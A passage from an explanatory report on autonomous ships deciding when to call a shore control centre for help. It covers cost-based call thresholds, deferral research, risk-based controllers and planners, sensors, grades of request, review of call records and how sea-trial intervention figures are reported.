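The ship should call when *p*, the probability of an accident if it acts alone, is greater than *c* ÷ (*eL*), where *c* is the cost of a call, *e* is the share of the risk that the operator removes and *L* is the loss from an accident. If a call costs 200 dollars, an accident costs 5 million dollars and the operator removes 80 per cent of the risk, the threshold is 200 ÷ (0.8 × 5,000,000) = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. All three inputs are assumptions. Raising the loss to 50 million dollars, because people might die, would lower the threshold to 1 in 200,000.

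With the first set of figures, the ship must be 99.995 per cent sure that acting alone won't cause an accident. That is different from being sure what an object is. In the fog case, the ship gave the faint echo an 83 per cent chance of being a boat. If slowing down and turning away would still lead it to hit a real boat once in 1,000 times, *p* would be about 1 in 1,200 and the ship should call. With miles of clear water on both sides, the risk might be only one in a million and the ship would not need to call, although the echo would be just as likely to be a boat.

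### What goes into the cost of a call

Wages are the smallest part of the 200 dollars. A 12-minute call takes eight dollars of the operator's time. If that were the only cost, the threshold would be 1 in 500,000, so saving it rarely justifies not calling. If the ship costs 20,000 dollars a day to run, the six minutes it loses by slowing down during the call cost another 83 dollars.

The rest is the risk to other ships. In the previous section's example, ten ships each call every four hours, and one call in ten is urgent. The chance that one of the other nine ships makes an urgent call during those 12 minutes is therefore about 4.5 per cent. If a late answer adds 1 in 2,000 to that ship's chance of a 5-million-dollar accident, the expected cost is about 110 dollars.

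| Situation | Cost of the call | Share of risk removed | Call if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only the operator's time | $8 | 80% | 1 in 500,000 |
| Adding delay and risk to other ships | $200 | 80% | 1 in 20,000 |
| The operator sees the same poor picture | $200 | 10% | 1 in 2,500 |
| Four other ships are waiting in the fog | $10,100 | 80% | 1 in 400 |
| Both of the last two | $10,100 | 10% | 1 in 50 |

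The fourth row assumes that each waiting ship runs the extra risk of 1 in 2,000. In that row, the ship in the fog case, with a risk of 1 in 1,200, should leave the operator to the others. But the rule can fail when each ship applies it by itself. If all five ships had a risk of 1 in 1,200 and reasoned the same way, none would call, and the operator would have nothing to do. Each ship should therefore send its estimated risk and its deadline, and the centre should decide whom to help first. The operator's attention is scarce, but a short message waiting in a queue uses hardly any of it.

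In the last row, a ship with a 1 in 60 chance of an accident could carry on without asking. This is because the rule compares only two choices, calling and continuing with the planned manoeuvre. If the operator is overloaded or can't help, the ship should look for a fallback that lowers *p*, such as slowing down or waiting outside the fishing ground.

The operator's share, *e*, also depends on the centre. The canal-ferry experiment by Veitch and colleagues suggests that the same person might remove most of the risk when the centre is quiet but little of it when it is busy. If an operator takes the controls seconds before a collision and turns the wrong way, *e* is negative and no value of *p* justifies handing over control.

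### From rejected letters to support calls

The rule is a version of one that engineers developed for pattern recognition, such as reading printed letters. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a recognition program should withhold its answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *t* for withholding one, the program should withhold its best answer whenever the probability that it is wrong is above *t*. For a ship, withholding an answer means calling for support, and *t* is *c* ÷ *L*, provided the operator always decides correctly. *Learning with Rejection* compares withholding an answer to an automated phone line passing a caller to a human agent. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, knowing when a model is wrong can be as important as its average performance in safety-critical uses.

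Operators make mistakes too, and Chow's rule has no term for them. Research on "learning to defer", which *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) traces to Madras and colleagues, also counts the losses from the expert's decisions. The software learns to keep the cases it handles well and pass on those where the expert's answer is enough of an improvement to justify asking. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the condition in almost the same form as the ship's rule: asking is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than the expert's fee.

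A centre has navigators, engineers and captains, so a ship may also have to choose whom to ask. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers methods that give each expert a separate cost for each case. If a cooling pump is failing, an engineer might remove 90 per cent of the risk and a navigator 10 per cent, so the ship should call the engineer even if the engineer's time costs more.

These methods need examples to learn from, and a control centre would struggle to supply them. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* notes that most earlier work assumes that information about experts' costs is already available, although collecting it during training is expensive. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026) studies a problem more like the control centre's, in which experts can review only a limited queue and the software gets no feedback on answers it accepts without review. A collision would be obvious,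 but when a boat passes safely, nobody learns whether the ship was right not to call or just lucky.

One version of learning to defer trains the main model together with the rule for handing over to a human. This makes sense for a phone line, where a human agent is always available. On a ship, it could produce navigation software that is weak in the situations it usually hands over, and the ship would have to handle those alone if its data link failed. It seems safer to train the navigation software on all situations first and add the handover rule afterwards.

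### Missed calls and needless calls

Whatever method the ship uses, it gives each situation a score and calls when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the situations that need a person but also produces more needless calls. A designer can plot one against the other as a single curve, on which each point corresponds to a possible threshold.

The next table shows four invented settings of the same software. The low setting is the example from the previous section, in which 20 of 10,000 situations needed a person.

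| Setting | Situations caught | Missed | Needless calls | Extra calls for each further one caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 15 | 5 | 10 | |
| Medium | 18 | 2 | 60 | 18 |
| Low | 19 | 1 | 200 | 141 |
| Very low | 20 | 0 | 1,000 | 801 |

Suppose one missed situation in 100 ends in an accident. With the same loss and the same operator as before, each miss then costs 0.01 × 0.8 × 5,000,000 = 40,000 dollars. Going from the medium to the low setting prevents one miss and takes 141 more calls, which is worthwhile because the calls cost only 28,200 dollars. Going on to the very low setting would prevent one more miss but cost another 160,200 dollars, which is too much. The low setting remains the best of the four for any cost per call between about 50 and 280 dollars, so the designer does not need an exact figure for that cost.

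Accuracy matters more for the shape of the curve, especially at the end where the software misses almost nothing. The designer has to estimate that end from very few cases. If the software missed one situation out of 20 in testing, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to about a quarter.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the refusal rate at each threshold. Suppose a company lowers the threshold from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 and gets 1,000 more calls. Each comes from a situation with a risk between those two values, so together they account for an expected 0.05 to 0.1 accidents. The company could work this out from its call records without waiting for an accident. However, the calculation depends on the accuracy of the software's probabilities. If the software is overconfident in fog, the situations in which it doesn't call will look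 safer than they are.

### Ships that calculate their own risk

Researchers at the Norwegian university NTNU have been developing ships that estimate risk during the voyage and act on it, an approach they call supervisory risk control. *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, by Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, describes how to build the risk model in two stages. Engineers first list the ways the ship's control could become unsafe. They then turn the list into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each item's probability depends on the items feeding into it.

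Their example is an uncrewed ship with a supervisor ashore, and the accident they consider is a collision. They looked at one unsafe action, in which the software chooses a new route that brings an obstacle too close, and found seven scenarios that could lead to it:

- another vessel does something unexpected;
- the ship's estimate of its own position or motion is wrong;
- its estimate of the obstacle's position or motion is wrong;
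- it misidentifies the obstacle;
- it fails to detect one of several obstacles;
- it has no safe route left;
- it can't turn sharply enough to follow the route.

These scenarios have seventeen inputs, including visibility, weather, traffic density, the speed of both vessels, the width of the safe water and the reliability of detection, tracking and classification. The network's structure also matters. For example, misidentifying an obstacle leads to a collision through a wrong prediction of what the obstacle will do, so the network first connects the misidentification to the wrong prediction.

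This covers most of what makes a ship need help, including the quality of its own sensors. But Utne and colleagues did not fill in the probabilities or validate the model, so a ship can't yet use it to judge whether its risk is above 1 in 20,000. They propose that a controller weigh the network's output against fuel use and delay, because no ship can avoid risk without regard to either. In their example, the supervisor can change the voyage or start a fallback, and the software's task is to update the route. They don't analyse calling the supervisor as an action. But they suggest that a later system could choose the right level of autonomy for the conditions, which would be close to deciding when to call.

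Johansen and Utne (2022), in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships*, connected a network of this kind to a controller that accounts for both risk and operating costs. The controller could change which machinery was running, which control mode the ship used and what speed it aimed for. In their case study, it chose settings that kept the ship under safe control along a route in changing conditions. Such a controller can slow the ship down when risk rises, but asking for help is not one of its options.

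*Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* (Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues, 2023) added electronic charts and compared the controller with data from a crewed ship on two coastal routes. The controller's speed and manoeuvres were similar to the crew's. This is encouraging for ordinary sailing but gives little evidence about support calls, because a system can match a crew on two normal voyages and still fail to recognise the rare situation in which the crew would have woken the master. Johansen's thesis, *Risk-Based Control of Autonomous Surface Ship* (2024), also includes a later paper with Utne on collaboration between people and the automation.

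### A planner with a price and a limit

Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, put a Bayesian network inside the software that plans the ship's path. The planner builds a tree of possible paths from the ship's position. At points along each branch, it uses the network to estimate how likely a collision or grounding would be, given the ship's heading and the time it would pass. The inputs include how closely and how soon another vessel will pass, its speed relative to the ship, the water depth, the distance to shore and the traffic.

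For each of the two hazards, the network returns probabilities for five levels of severity. Their weights are 0 for negligible, 4 for marginal, 16 for moderate, 64 for critical and 256 for catastrophic. The planner multiplies each probability by its weight, adds the results and divides by 256, which gives a risk index *r* between 0 and 1. It then combines the two hazards:

*r* = 1 − (1 − *r*<sub>collision</sub>)(1 − *r*<sub>grounding</sub>).

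The index *r* affects the path in two ways. First, the planner favours paths with a lower total penalty, and with the published settings each metre adds 0.1 + 90*r*, leaving aside a separate penalty for turns. One metre at an index of 0.01 therefore adds as much as ten metres with no risk, so the planner will travel up to ten risk-free metres to avoid it. Second, the planner rejects any stretch where *r* exceeds 0.15 at a sampled point, however short the stretch is and however much time it would save.

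Gezer and colleagues tested the planner in a simulation of a 36-metre research vessel entering the harbour of Kristiansund in Norway through a narrow passage with shallows on both sides. The vessel kept a constant speed of 3 metres per second, and the planner assumed that other vessels would hold their course and speed. It replanned continuously, changing the route as another vessel moved through the area. The stored results also form a map that shows whether collision or grounding made a place risky. Gezer and colleagues suggest sending this map to a remote control centre, where it could help an operator see why the ship chose its route.

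The limit of 0.15 is a value on a risk index, not an accident probability. For a single hazard, an index of 0.15 could mean a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe or a 60 per cent chance of a critical accident, and neither would be acceptable. Gezer and colleagues did not calibrate the network to accident data, and they use its values only to compare one place with another. The ship can therefore use the index to judge whether one channel is riskier than another, but not whether either is safe enough to enter without asking.

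The planner chooses between paths but cannot call for support. The published search stops only after it has found a path to the goal, so if every path broke the limit, it would go on searching. A ship in service would need a time limit on the search, and failing to find an acceptable path in that time would be a clear reason to call. The time limit has to leave room for the calculations, whose number grows with the square of the number of points in the tree. Doubling the points to get a better path takes about four times as long, which leaves the operator less time to respond.

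### When nobody knows the probability

The cost rule is less precise than it looks because *p* is tiny and poorly known. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk in a given type of situation is below 1 in 20,000, a company would need about 60,000 such situations without an accident. A ship that met ten a day would take more than 16 years, and by then its software would have changed many times.

Carmakers have the same problem, even though they have far more vehicles. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, compare the American rate of about one death per 74 million miles with the one to three million miles that each robotaxi company claimed at the time. Minor crashes are more common and give earlier evidence, but it is unclear how well they predict deadly ones. Near misses at sea would raise the same doubt, since a ship that often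 passes too close to ferries isn't necessarily more likely to run down a dinghy.

Being unsure about *p* usually favours calling. Suppose the designer thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 200,000. The rule uses the average of the two probabilities, which is about 1 in 4,000 because the higher one contributes nearly all of it. That is above the threshold of 1 in 20,000, so the ship should call, even though the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale is right at the threshold.

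*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule, which uses a single threshold, no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of data, and tests on images from several remote-sensing instruments supported the idea. A ship could similarly use a lower threshold for calling for help in fog or near small boats, where its estimates are worst. But each extra threshold needs its own data, and there is least data for those conditions.

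The loss *L* is easier to estimate than *p* but harder to agree on. *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making* (2025) tested three measures of risk on a surface vehicle that followed an underwater one: expected economic loss, the risk to an individual, and the probability of a hazardous event. The choice of measure affected the planned path in simulations and in trials in the Trondheimsfjord. A ship that counted only economic loss would call for help sooner about an empty luxury yacht than about a cheap fishing boat with two people in it. Utne (2025) writes in *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems* that measuring risk in a form that a control system can use is still a challenge.

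### Waiting for another radar sweep

The ship can also keep watching for a minute before deciding whether to call or act alone. Suppose the faint echo now gives a risk of 1 in 5,000, or an expected loss of 1,000 dollars. There is a 60 per cent chance that another minute of radar will show that the echo is harmless. Otherwise the risk rises to 1 in 2,000 and the ship calls.

| Choice | Share of risk the operator removes | Expected cost |
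|---|---|---|
| Act alone | | $1,000 |
| Call now | 80% | $400 |
| Wait a minute, then call if necessary | Still 80% | $280 |
| Wait a minute, then call if necessary | Only 60%, because less time is left | $480 |

Waiting is the best choice if the operator will still have enough time afterwards, but a poor one otherwise. In this case, the ship should wait only if the chance of the operator having enough time is above 68 per cent. With the boat two miles ahead, the operator had 2.2 minutes to spare, so the ship could wait for one minute. When fog cut the detection distance to one mile, there was no time to spare, even though waiting would have provided the most useful information in those conditions.

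Software that reconsiders after every sweep may also calculate each time that waiting a few more seconds is worthwhile, and so delay the call until it is too late for anyone to help. The designer should set the latest time for a call in advance, as the response deadline minus the operator's maximum response time, and let the software wait only until then.

### The same mistake on every ship

The rule treats each decision separately, but ships with the same software make the same mistakes. Suppose the software misreads a certain kind of tow and estimates the risk of an accident at 1 in 20,000 when it is really 1 in 200. A single ship that meets ten such tows a year would have an accident about once in 20 years, which its owner might call bad luck, but a fleet of 100 such ships would have five accidents a year on average.

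Koopman and Widen write that putting the same computer driver in every vehicle lets the whole fleet learn from one vehicle's experience, but also lets one defective update cause a cluster of serious crashes before anyone can withdraw it. Shared software that misjudges tows could endanger many ships at once, while a human officer who makes the same mistake endangers one ship at a time.

Expected loss is the same whether 20 accidents are spread over 20 years or happen in one week, but rescue services, ports and insurers treat the two differently. If a cluster is worse than the same accidents spread out, *L* should be higher for any decision that many ships will make in the same way, and the ships should call earlier.

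Shared errors also set a minimum value for *p*. The software's own estimate leaves out the chance that it is wrong despite high confidence, so the designer has to add that chance. If such errors alone caused an accident once in 10,000 decisions, *p* would always be above 1 in 20,000, and under the rule the ship would call about everything. That would suggest the ship isn't ready to sail without constant supervision.

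### Limits that no saving can override

Alternatively, the ship could follow fixed limits, without weighing how much a call would disrupt the operator. For example, it could call whenever visibility falls below 1,000 metres. Seafarers' duty to call the master if in any doubt works the same way, since it applies even when the master is tired or busy.

Some limits can be set without estimating how likely a failure is. Utne and colleagues mention a system already in use on ships that hold position with thrusters. It repeatedly checks whether the ship could still hold position after any single failure in its thrusters or power supply, and raises an alarm if it could not. They suggest extending the idea to navigation and to radar and visual sensors. An autonomous ship could then call the control centre whenever losing one more sensor would leave it unable to navigate safely.

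Fixed limits also protect people who have no say in the calculation. When a ship acts without calling, its owner saves the cost of the call, but the crew of a fishing boat bears much of the risk. Koopman and Widen argue that reducing total harm doesn't make a vehicle acceptable if it shifts risk onto a vulnerable group. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated cars halve the number of road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Autonomous ships that prevented many collisions between freighters but ran down more dinghies would meet a similar objection.

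The cost rule can reward understaffing, because ships call for help less often when each operator has more of them to supervise. If the operator in the earlier example had 20 ships instead of ten, an urgent call would be more likely to arrive during any other call. This would raise the cost of a call from 200 to about 330 dollars, and the threshold from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

Small risks also add up. If a ship met ten situations a day with a risk just below the threshold and never called, it would have an accident every five and a half years on average. Each decision would be correct by the cost rule, but few flag states would approve the ship. For comparison, Utne and colleagues cite IMO's proposed limits for new ships, which are a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a crew member and 1 in 100,000 for a passenger or a third party. Those limits apply to one person over a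 whole year, so they can't be used directly as a threshold for a single decision, and Utne and colleagues call the conversion highly challenging.

Every fixed limit contains a trade-off, even if nobody has written it down. If calls cost 200 dollars and operators remove 80 per cent of the risk, a rule to call at any risk above one in a million implies that an accident costs 250 million dollars. Similarly, if raising the visibility limit from 1,000 to 2,000 metres would add 100 calls a year, a designer who leaves it at 1,000 has decided that the extra safety isn't worth 20,000 dollars a year. Setting a very high visibility limit doesn't avoid the trade-off, because the extra calls take operators' attention away from other ships and can make those ships less safe.

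The reply is correct and gives a reason to calculate what a limit implies, but it doesn't justify abolishing the limit. A flag state can check a visibility limit against a measurement, but would find it much harder to check a probability of 1 in 20,000 that the navigation software calculated using the shipowner's figure for the cost of a call.

The two approaches also work together. Gezer and colleagues' planner minimises a cost but never crosses its risk limit. *A Bayesian Approach to Supervisory Risk Control of AUVs* describes an underwater vehicle beneath sea ice that gets as much as it can from its mission while keeping the predicted risk below a set level. For support calls, the safest combination lets the cost rule add calls to the fixed list but never remove any.

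## How can a ship need fewer calls without taking more risk?

A ship can make fewer support calls because it is uncertain less often, or because its designers have raised the threshold for calling. Only the first reduces calls without adding risk, but the number of calls alone doesn't show which has happened. In the previous section's example, raising the threshold from low to medium cut calls from 219 to 78 but increased missed situations from one to two.

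A company can separate the two effects by keeping the threshold fixed while it changes something else. If the ship gets a better radar and then calls less often, the radar has probably removed some of the doubt. The software might instead have become overconfident, so the company should also check a random sample of scenes in which the ship didn't call. If the radar did reduce the doubt, the company should find no more errors there than before.

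### Turning early and slowing down

In the fog case, the ship can't tell whether the faint echo is a boat, but if it can pass a mile away, it doesn't need to know. For a stationary object at distance R, the turn θ that takes the ship past at distance d satisfies sin θ = d/R. To pass a mile off, the ship must turn 19 degrees at three miles, 30 degrees at two miles and 90 degrees at one mile. Turning at three miles adds about a third of a mile to the trip, or less than two minutes at 12 knots. At the running cost of 20,000 dollars a day assumed earlier, that is about 24 dollars, compared with 200 dollars for a call.

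The ship should still make its fixed call when the fog arrives. The turn avoids only the second call, about the echo, and only if the water on that side is clear. In practice, the planner would turn the ship more than 19 degrees so that other ships notice the turn, and would keep tracking the echo in case it is a boat moving the same way.

Slowing down also gives the ship more time, but over a long stretch it costs more than a call. Crossing a 12-mile fog bank takes an hour longer at 6 knots than at 12, which costs about 830 dollars. Part of that cost is unavoidable, because the COLREGs require a safe speed in fog.

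The software must also be able to change the ship's speed. MarineLink's *K Line Conducts 1,000 Mile Autonomous Voyage Trial* reports that during test voyages of Hokuren Maru No. 2 that began in October 2023, the system proposed avoidance routes and steered, but the shipping company K Line had not yet developed automatic speed control. The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* reports that this work continued in 2025, before the ship received its certificate in January 2026.

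### Better sensors, on the ship and ashore

An extra sensor can reduce the need for people even if the rest of the system stays the same. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, give the example of an ordinary autopilot in waters with obstacles. Someone has to watch the autopilot continuously if it works alone, but with an anti-collision radar that alerts an operator early enough, nobody has to watch until the alert.

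A radar on a headland could help in the fog case because it covers the same water from another angle. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of small boats there and reports a false echo 5 per cent of the time when there is no boat. If it also detected something, the probability of a boat would rise from 0.83 to 0.99, and the ship could plan around a boat without calling the control centre. If it detected nothing, the probability would fall only to 0.34, so the ship would still have to keep clear.

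Braga and Fjørtoft (2025), in *MASS operations in port calls*, describe two attempts to use sensors ashore. The IMAT project developed and tested land-based sensors for control centres, and a test bed in Bremerhaven combined optical sensors spread around the port. Fog would affect optical sensors ashore as well as the ship's cameras. Braga and Fjørtoft also name uneven port equipment and the lack of common standards as significant barriers, so a ship that could manage without calling its control centre in one port might need to call in the next.

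More equipment also means more faults. *Learning to Swim* (Ugé and Hochgeschurz, 2021) sets out when the software in B ZERO, a project to leave a ship's bridge unattended for eight hours, must hand over to an officer on board. The officer must take over immediately if any one of 12 systems fails, including the radar and the echo sounder. If each system failed once every two years, the officer would have to take over six times a year. With a second radar, the ship could keep navigating after losing one. It would still have to report the loss of its backup, but the operator can deal with a report much faster than a takeover.

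### Learning what other ships intend

Another vessel's crew or a traffic service can tell the ship what that crew intends to do. If a coaster's planned route shows a turn towards harbour in two miles, the software has less need to ask an operator what the coaster will do.

An April 2026 trial in Singapore tested part of this exchange, according to NYK (2026). An autonomous car carrier sent its voyage plan to prototypes of the port authority's next traffic management system and received a pilotage route from a support system ashore. The trial verified that the data got through but did not measure whether the ship needed less help.

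The small boat in the fog would probably not send a route. A larger ship may send one that is out of date or false. The software can use a received route to predict what the other ship will do, but it should keep an avoidance plan ready in case the prediction is wrong.

### Avoiding hard passages, or staffing them

A ship can avoid some calls by taking another route. A ten-mile detour at 12 knots takes 50 minutes and costs about 690 dollars, not counting any extra fuel. It would have to prevent at least four calls for the savings on calls alone to cover that cost. Leaving port an hour after the fishing fleet might prevent as many calls for less money. Either change can bring new risks, such as heavier seas further offshore.

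If the ship can't avoid a difficult passage, the centre can assign an operator in advance. Before departure, the B ZERO planners mark parts of the route as "autonomy-incapable" if they are shallow, dangerous, covered by a vessel traffic service or expected to have bad weather. The software must hand over control when the ship is 12 minutes from such an area. Rødseth and Wennersberg regard planned handovers as part of the design, not as fallbacks.

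Suppose a passage takes 40 minutes, and a ship navigating it alone makes two 12-minute calls on average. Having an operator watch the whole passage takes 16 more minutes of the operator's time, or about 11 dollars in wages. The operator is then already watching when trouble starts, and the centre can schedule its ships to arrive at different times. The ship makes fewer calls but still needs people as much as before, so a company shouldn't present the reduction as an improvement in the software.

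Under strict rules like these, the software can do little near land. B ZERO also requires a takeover when the water under the keel is 50 metres deep or less, which would exclude most of the southern North Sea. The classification society ABS (2026) and three partners are studying a similar idea for a very large ore carrier, whose bridge would be empty only on deep-sea voyages and under defined conditions.

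Removing every call would be a poor goal. Rødseth and Wennersberg argue that once a control centre exists, having its operators handle some of the more complex situations is usually cheaper than automating them all.

### Asking for less than a takeover

A ship that does need help may not need someone to steer it. The table lists four kinds of request it could make, from the one that takes the least of the operator's attention to the one that takes the most.

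| Request | Example in the fog case | What the operator does | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Visibility 300 metres; slowing to 6 knots | Starts watching the ship | The ship continues at 6 knots |
| Ask one question | Are there fishing nets to starboard? | Answers, perhaps after a phone call | The ship assumes there are nets |
| Seek approval | Leave the planned route and pass two miles south of the fleet? | Accepts, rejects or chooses another manoeuvre | The ship doesn't enter the new route |
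| Transfer control | No safe course found; takeover needed within three minutes | Steers the ship | The ship enters its fallback state |

B ZERO has two of these grades. In an "evaluation", the officer assesses the situation and may choose one of the manoeuvres the software offers, but the software stays in control. In a "watch takeover", the officer must take over at once. An evaluation is required when visibility is three miles or less, or when a radar target is lost within 12 miles and no AIS data are available. A takeover is required in heavy traffic or in wind of force 8 or above. The fog case would therefore begin with an evaluation.

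Braga and Fjørtoft also treat a request for assistance as a step between normal operation and a call for direct control. In the Norwegian harbour trial, Christensen and colleagues told their five operators to monitor the vessel after an alert and take manual control if needed.

When the ship lacks only one fact it needs to choose a safe manoeuvre, it can ask the operator a question instead of handing over control. In the fog case, the radar shows no boats to starboard but can't detect nets. Suppose the operator phoned the fishing cooperative when the ship first reported the fog, and learned where the nets were. When the ship asks whether there are nets to starboard, the operator can answer in half a minute. If there are none, the ship turns; otherwise it slows down further and proposes another manoeuvre.

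Short questions also reduce the wait for other ships. In the earlier example of one operator with ten ships, calls waited an average of 12 minutes and took an average of 12 minutes to handle. If half of them became two-minute questions, the average wait would fall to just over four minutes. *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (Krogness, 2026) describes screens that show only the most critical information about several ships, then switch to a full view of one after an alert. Switching to the full view for every small question would hide the other ships too often, so the display has to suit the request.

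A ship that requests approval for routine manoeuvres can overburden its operator. Suzaku, the container ship in the 790-kilometre Japanese trial described earlier, made 107 automatic avoidance manoeuvres on its outward voyage, according to Riviera. If that voyage took half of the 40-hour round trip, the ship made about five an hour. An operator with six such ships would have to approve a manoeuvre about every two minutes, and would soon be approving them without looking.

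A narrow question can also hide an error in how the software has interpreted the scene. Software that had misidentified a tug and its tow as two unconnected vessels might request approval to pass between them. The operator therefore needs the original sensor images and a way to reject the software's description of the scene as well as its proposed manoeuvre.

### When silence counts as consent

Some designs would let the ship announce a manoeuvre and carry it out unless the operator objects within a set time, such as one minute. This saves the operator a click when the manoeuvre is obviously right. But an operator may be silent because they agree, because they haven't seen the message, or because they are helping another ship. If the data link has failed, they may also have sent an objection that never reached the ship.

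With one operator and ten ships, the earlier formula gives a 48 per cent chance that a call waits more than a minute. Nearly half of the announced manoeuvres would therefore go ahead before the operator was free to consider them, and the log would record them as approved.

If nobody answers, the ship still has to act, and a safe default is a manoeuvre it could make without approval, such as turning into clear water to avoid a possible boat. The ship should not treat silence as permission for anything that needs a person's approval, such as taking a shortcut through the fishing fleet to save time. The log should record "no answer", and the operator should have a button that means "seen, still deciding".

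### Learning from past calls

A control centre can use its call records to find out which doubts to remove. Reviewers could sort each call into one of three groups:

- **Needed:** a fixed rule required the call, or the ship had no manoeuvre that was acceptable under every plausible reading of the situation.
- **Needless:** the ship already had enough information to act safely, or had already called about the same thing.
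- **Late:** the ship needed help but left the operator less than the maximum response time.

The reviewers should judge each call by what the ship could have known at the time, preferably before they learn how the situation ended. Needless calls and late calls require different fixes. Needless calls might come from salt on a camera lens, in which case the ship needs a lens wiper rather than a higher threshold for calling, while late calls require an earlier trigger.

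The most important calls are those the ship should have made but didn't, so they don't appear in the record. Reviewers can look for them in cases where the operator took over without being called, the ship passed closer than it had planned, or another vessel turned suddenly. Random checks can also find cases where the software misread the scene but nothing went wrong.

*Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) describes a trial of a self-driving road shuttle in which the operators learned to recognise patterns in the shuttle's failures and took manual control before an incident could happen. These takeovers matter because a record of the system's own alarms would have missed them. The manufacturer refused to disclose its operational data, so the researchers had to rely on the operators' observations. A shipowner should secure access to such data before buying a system.

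The company can replay recorded sensor data through new software and compare when it would have called with when the ship actually called. A replay can show whether the software now recognises the tow, but not how the other crew would have reacted to a different manoeuvre. The company also needs records from every season. If it keeps them only for the MASS Code's minimum of 30 days, it can't test this year's software on data recorded in last year's fog.

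The company should widen the operational envelope only after that. Suppose the software is allowed to navigate with up to 10 vessels nearby and the company wants to raise the limit to 12. An operator could steer the ship through traffic of 11 or 12 vessels while the software runs without control of the ship, and the company could compare the software's plans with what the operator does. As with the random checks, the company would need about 300 such passages with no serious error to show that the error rate was below about 1 per cent. It would also need separate results for fog.

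Ugé and Hochgeschurz describe the same process from the designer's side. If tests show that the software doesn't behave as expected, the designers must either improve it or change the conditions in which it may operate. But B ZERO lets the master and selected staff adjust limits such as the minimum visibility, because the right value depends on the ship and crew. A master who was tired of being called could lower that limit to make the ship call less readily, with no new evidence that this was safe. The log should therefore include every change to the limits.

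Regulators can also grant ships more autonomy in steps. Japan inspects a ship twice, according to NYK (2026). After the first inspection, people stay involved in every task, and the ship may operate with more autonomy only after it passes the second. Even in commercial service, Genbu sails without human intervention only in designated waters, as The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports.

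### What the sea trials counted

Published trial results mostly give the share of a voyage under automation, not the number of times people stepped in. The table adds three trials to those of Suzaku and Hokuren Maru No. 2. gCaptain reported on the gas carrier Prism Courage, which sailed from Texas to South Korea. Samsung Heavy Industries' *AI Autonomous Navigation Technology Developed by SHI Successfully Crosses the Pacific* describes a test on a large container ship. *Lessons learned from the trial operation of an autonomous urban passenger ferry* (Alsos, Saghafian and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures for milliAmpere2, a small passenger ferry in Trondheim.

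| Trial | Reported result | Measured over |
|---|---|---|
| Suzaku, 2022 | Autonomy in use 99% of the time | 790 km in 40 hours |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2, 2023 | System in use about 96% on average | Three voyages, but only the sea area in its design domain |
| Prism Courage, 2022 | Half the distance sailed autonomously | 10,800 nautical miles in 33 days |
| Samsung's system, 2025 | Adjusted to weather and route without crew intervention | 10,000 km across the Pacific |
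| milliAmpere2, 2022 | Almost 500 trips completed | 100 metres per trip, or about 50 km in all |

One per cent of Suzaku's 40 hours is 24 minutes. People might have stepped in once for 24 minutes or 24 times for a minute each, which would be very different for a control centre with other ships to support.

The 96 per cent figure for Hokuren Maru No. 2 covers only the waters where the designers intended the system to work, known as its design domain. If that domain covered 80 per cent of the route, the system was in use for only about 77 per cent of the voyage. Adding a difficult stretch to the domain could lower the figure even if the software had improved. The crew also performed their normal navigation duties throughout.

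Samsung's system made 224 automatic control manoeuvres and analysed the weather every three hours, and the crew did not intervene. This is a good result for adjusting a ship to the weather on the open ocean, but it gives little evidence about how the system would handle a fishing ground in fog. The ferry trial had many more trips, but they all crossed the same short stretch of water. Even 500 trips without a serious failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in 170 trips.

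These results cannot be compared directly or used to work out how many operators a centre needs. For either purpose, companies would have to publish the number of interventions per 100 hours in each kind of weather and traffic, and whether the ship or a person started each one.

### A lower rate can hide a higher risk

A Norwegian ferry contract will soon produce figures closer to an intervention rate. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?* (2026) describes the contract's requirements for the route between Lavik and Oppedal. From 2027, the ferries must make at least 10 per cent of departures without human intervention and run for five consecutive days without it. By 2034, the targets rise to 80 per cent and 20 days. The ferry company must log every manual override and could face penalties of up to 240 million kroner if it misses the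 targets.

Automation also counted for 30 of the 100 points used to award the contract, according to the tender document *Drift av riksvegferjesambandet E39 Lavik ‐ Oppedal* (Statens vegvesen, the Norwegian Public Roads Administration, 2024). The assessors considered how little human intervention each proposal needed, but also how robust it was and how well the control centre would work.

Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos, researchers at NTNU, warn that the penalties could make crews hesitate. They expect people to act in clear danger, but Aalberg thinks sanctions may make them less willing to take control when a situation is uncertain. The target for consecutive days could make this worse. A captain with a vague doubt on day 19 would know that taking over might restart the count. The intervention rate would then fall because people had stopped acting on their doubts. This prediction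 follows from the contract's penalties and target; it is not a finding from the ferries in service.

Counting every manual manoeuvre would also discourage practice. At another Norwegian ferry company, Bastø Fosen, the officer in charge must dock manually at least twice in each watch to keep up navigational skills, according to the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Does not fear for his job after first automatic fjord crossing*. In a watch with ten dockings, those two would limit automatic docking to 80 per cent. A sensible contract would count planned practice separately.

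The rate can also fall because the weather changed. Suppose a ship sails 1,000 hours in each half of the year.

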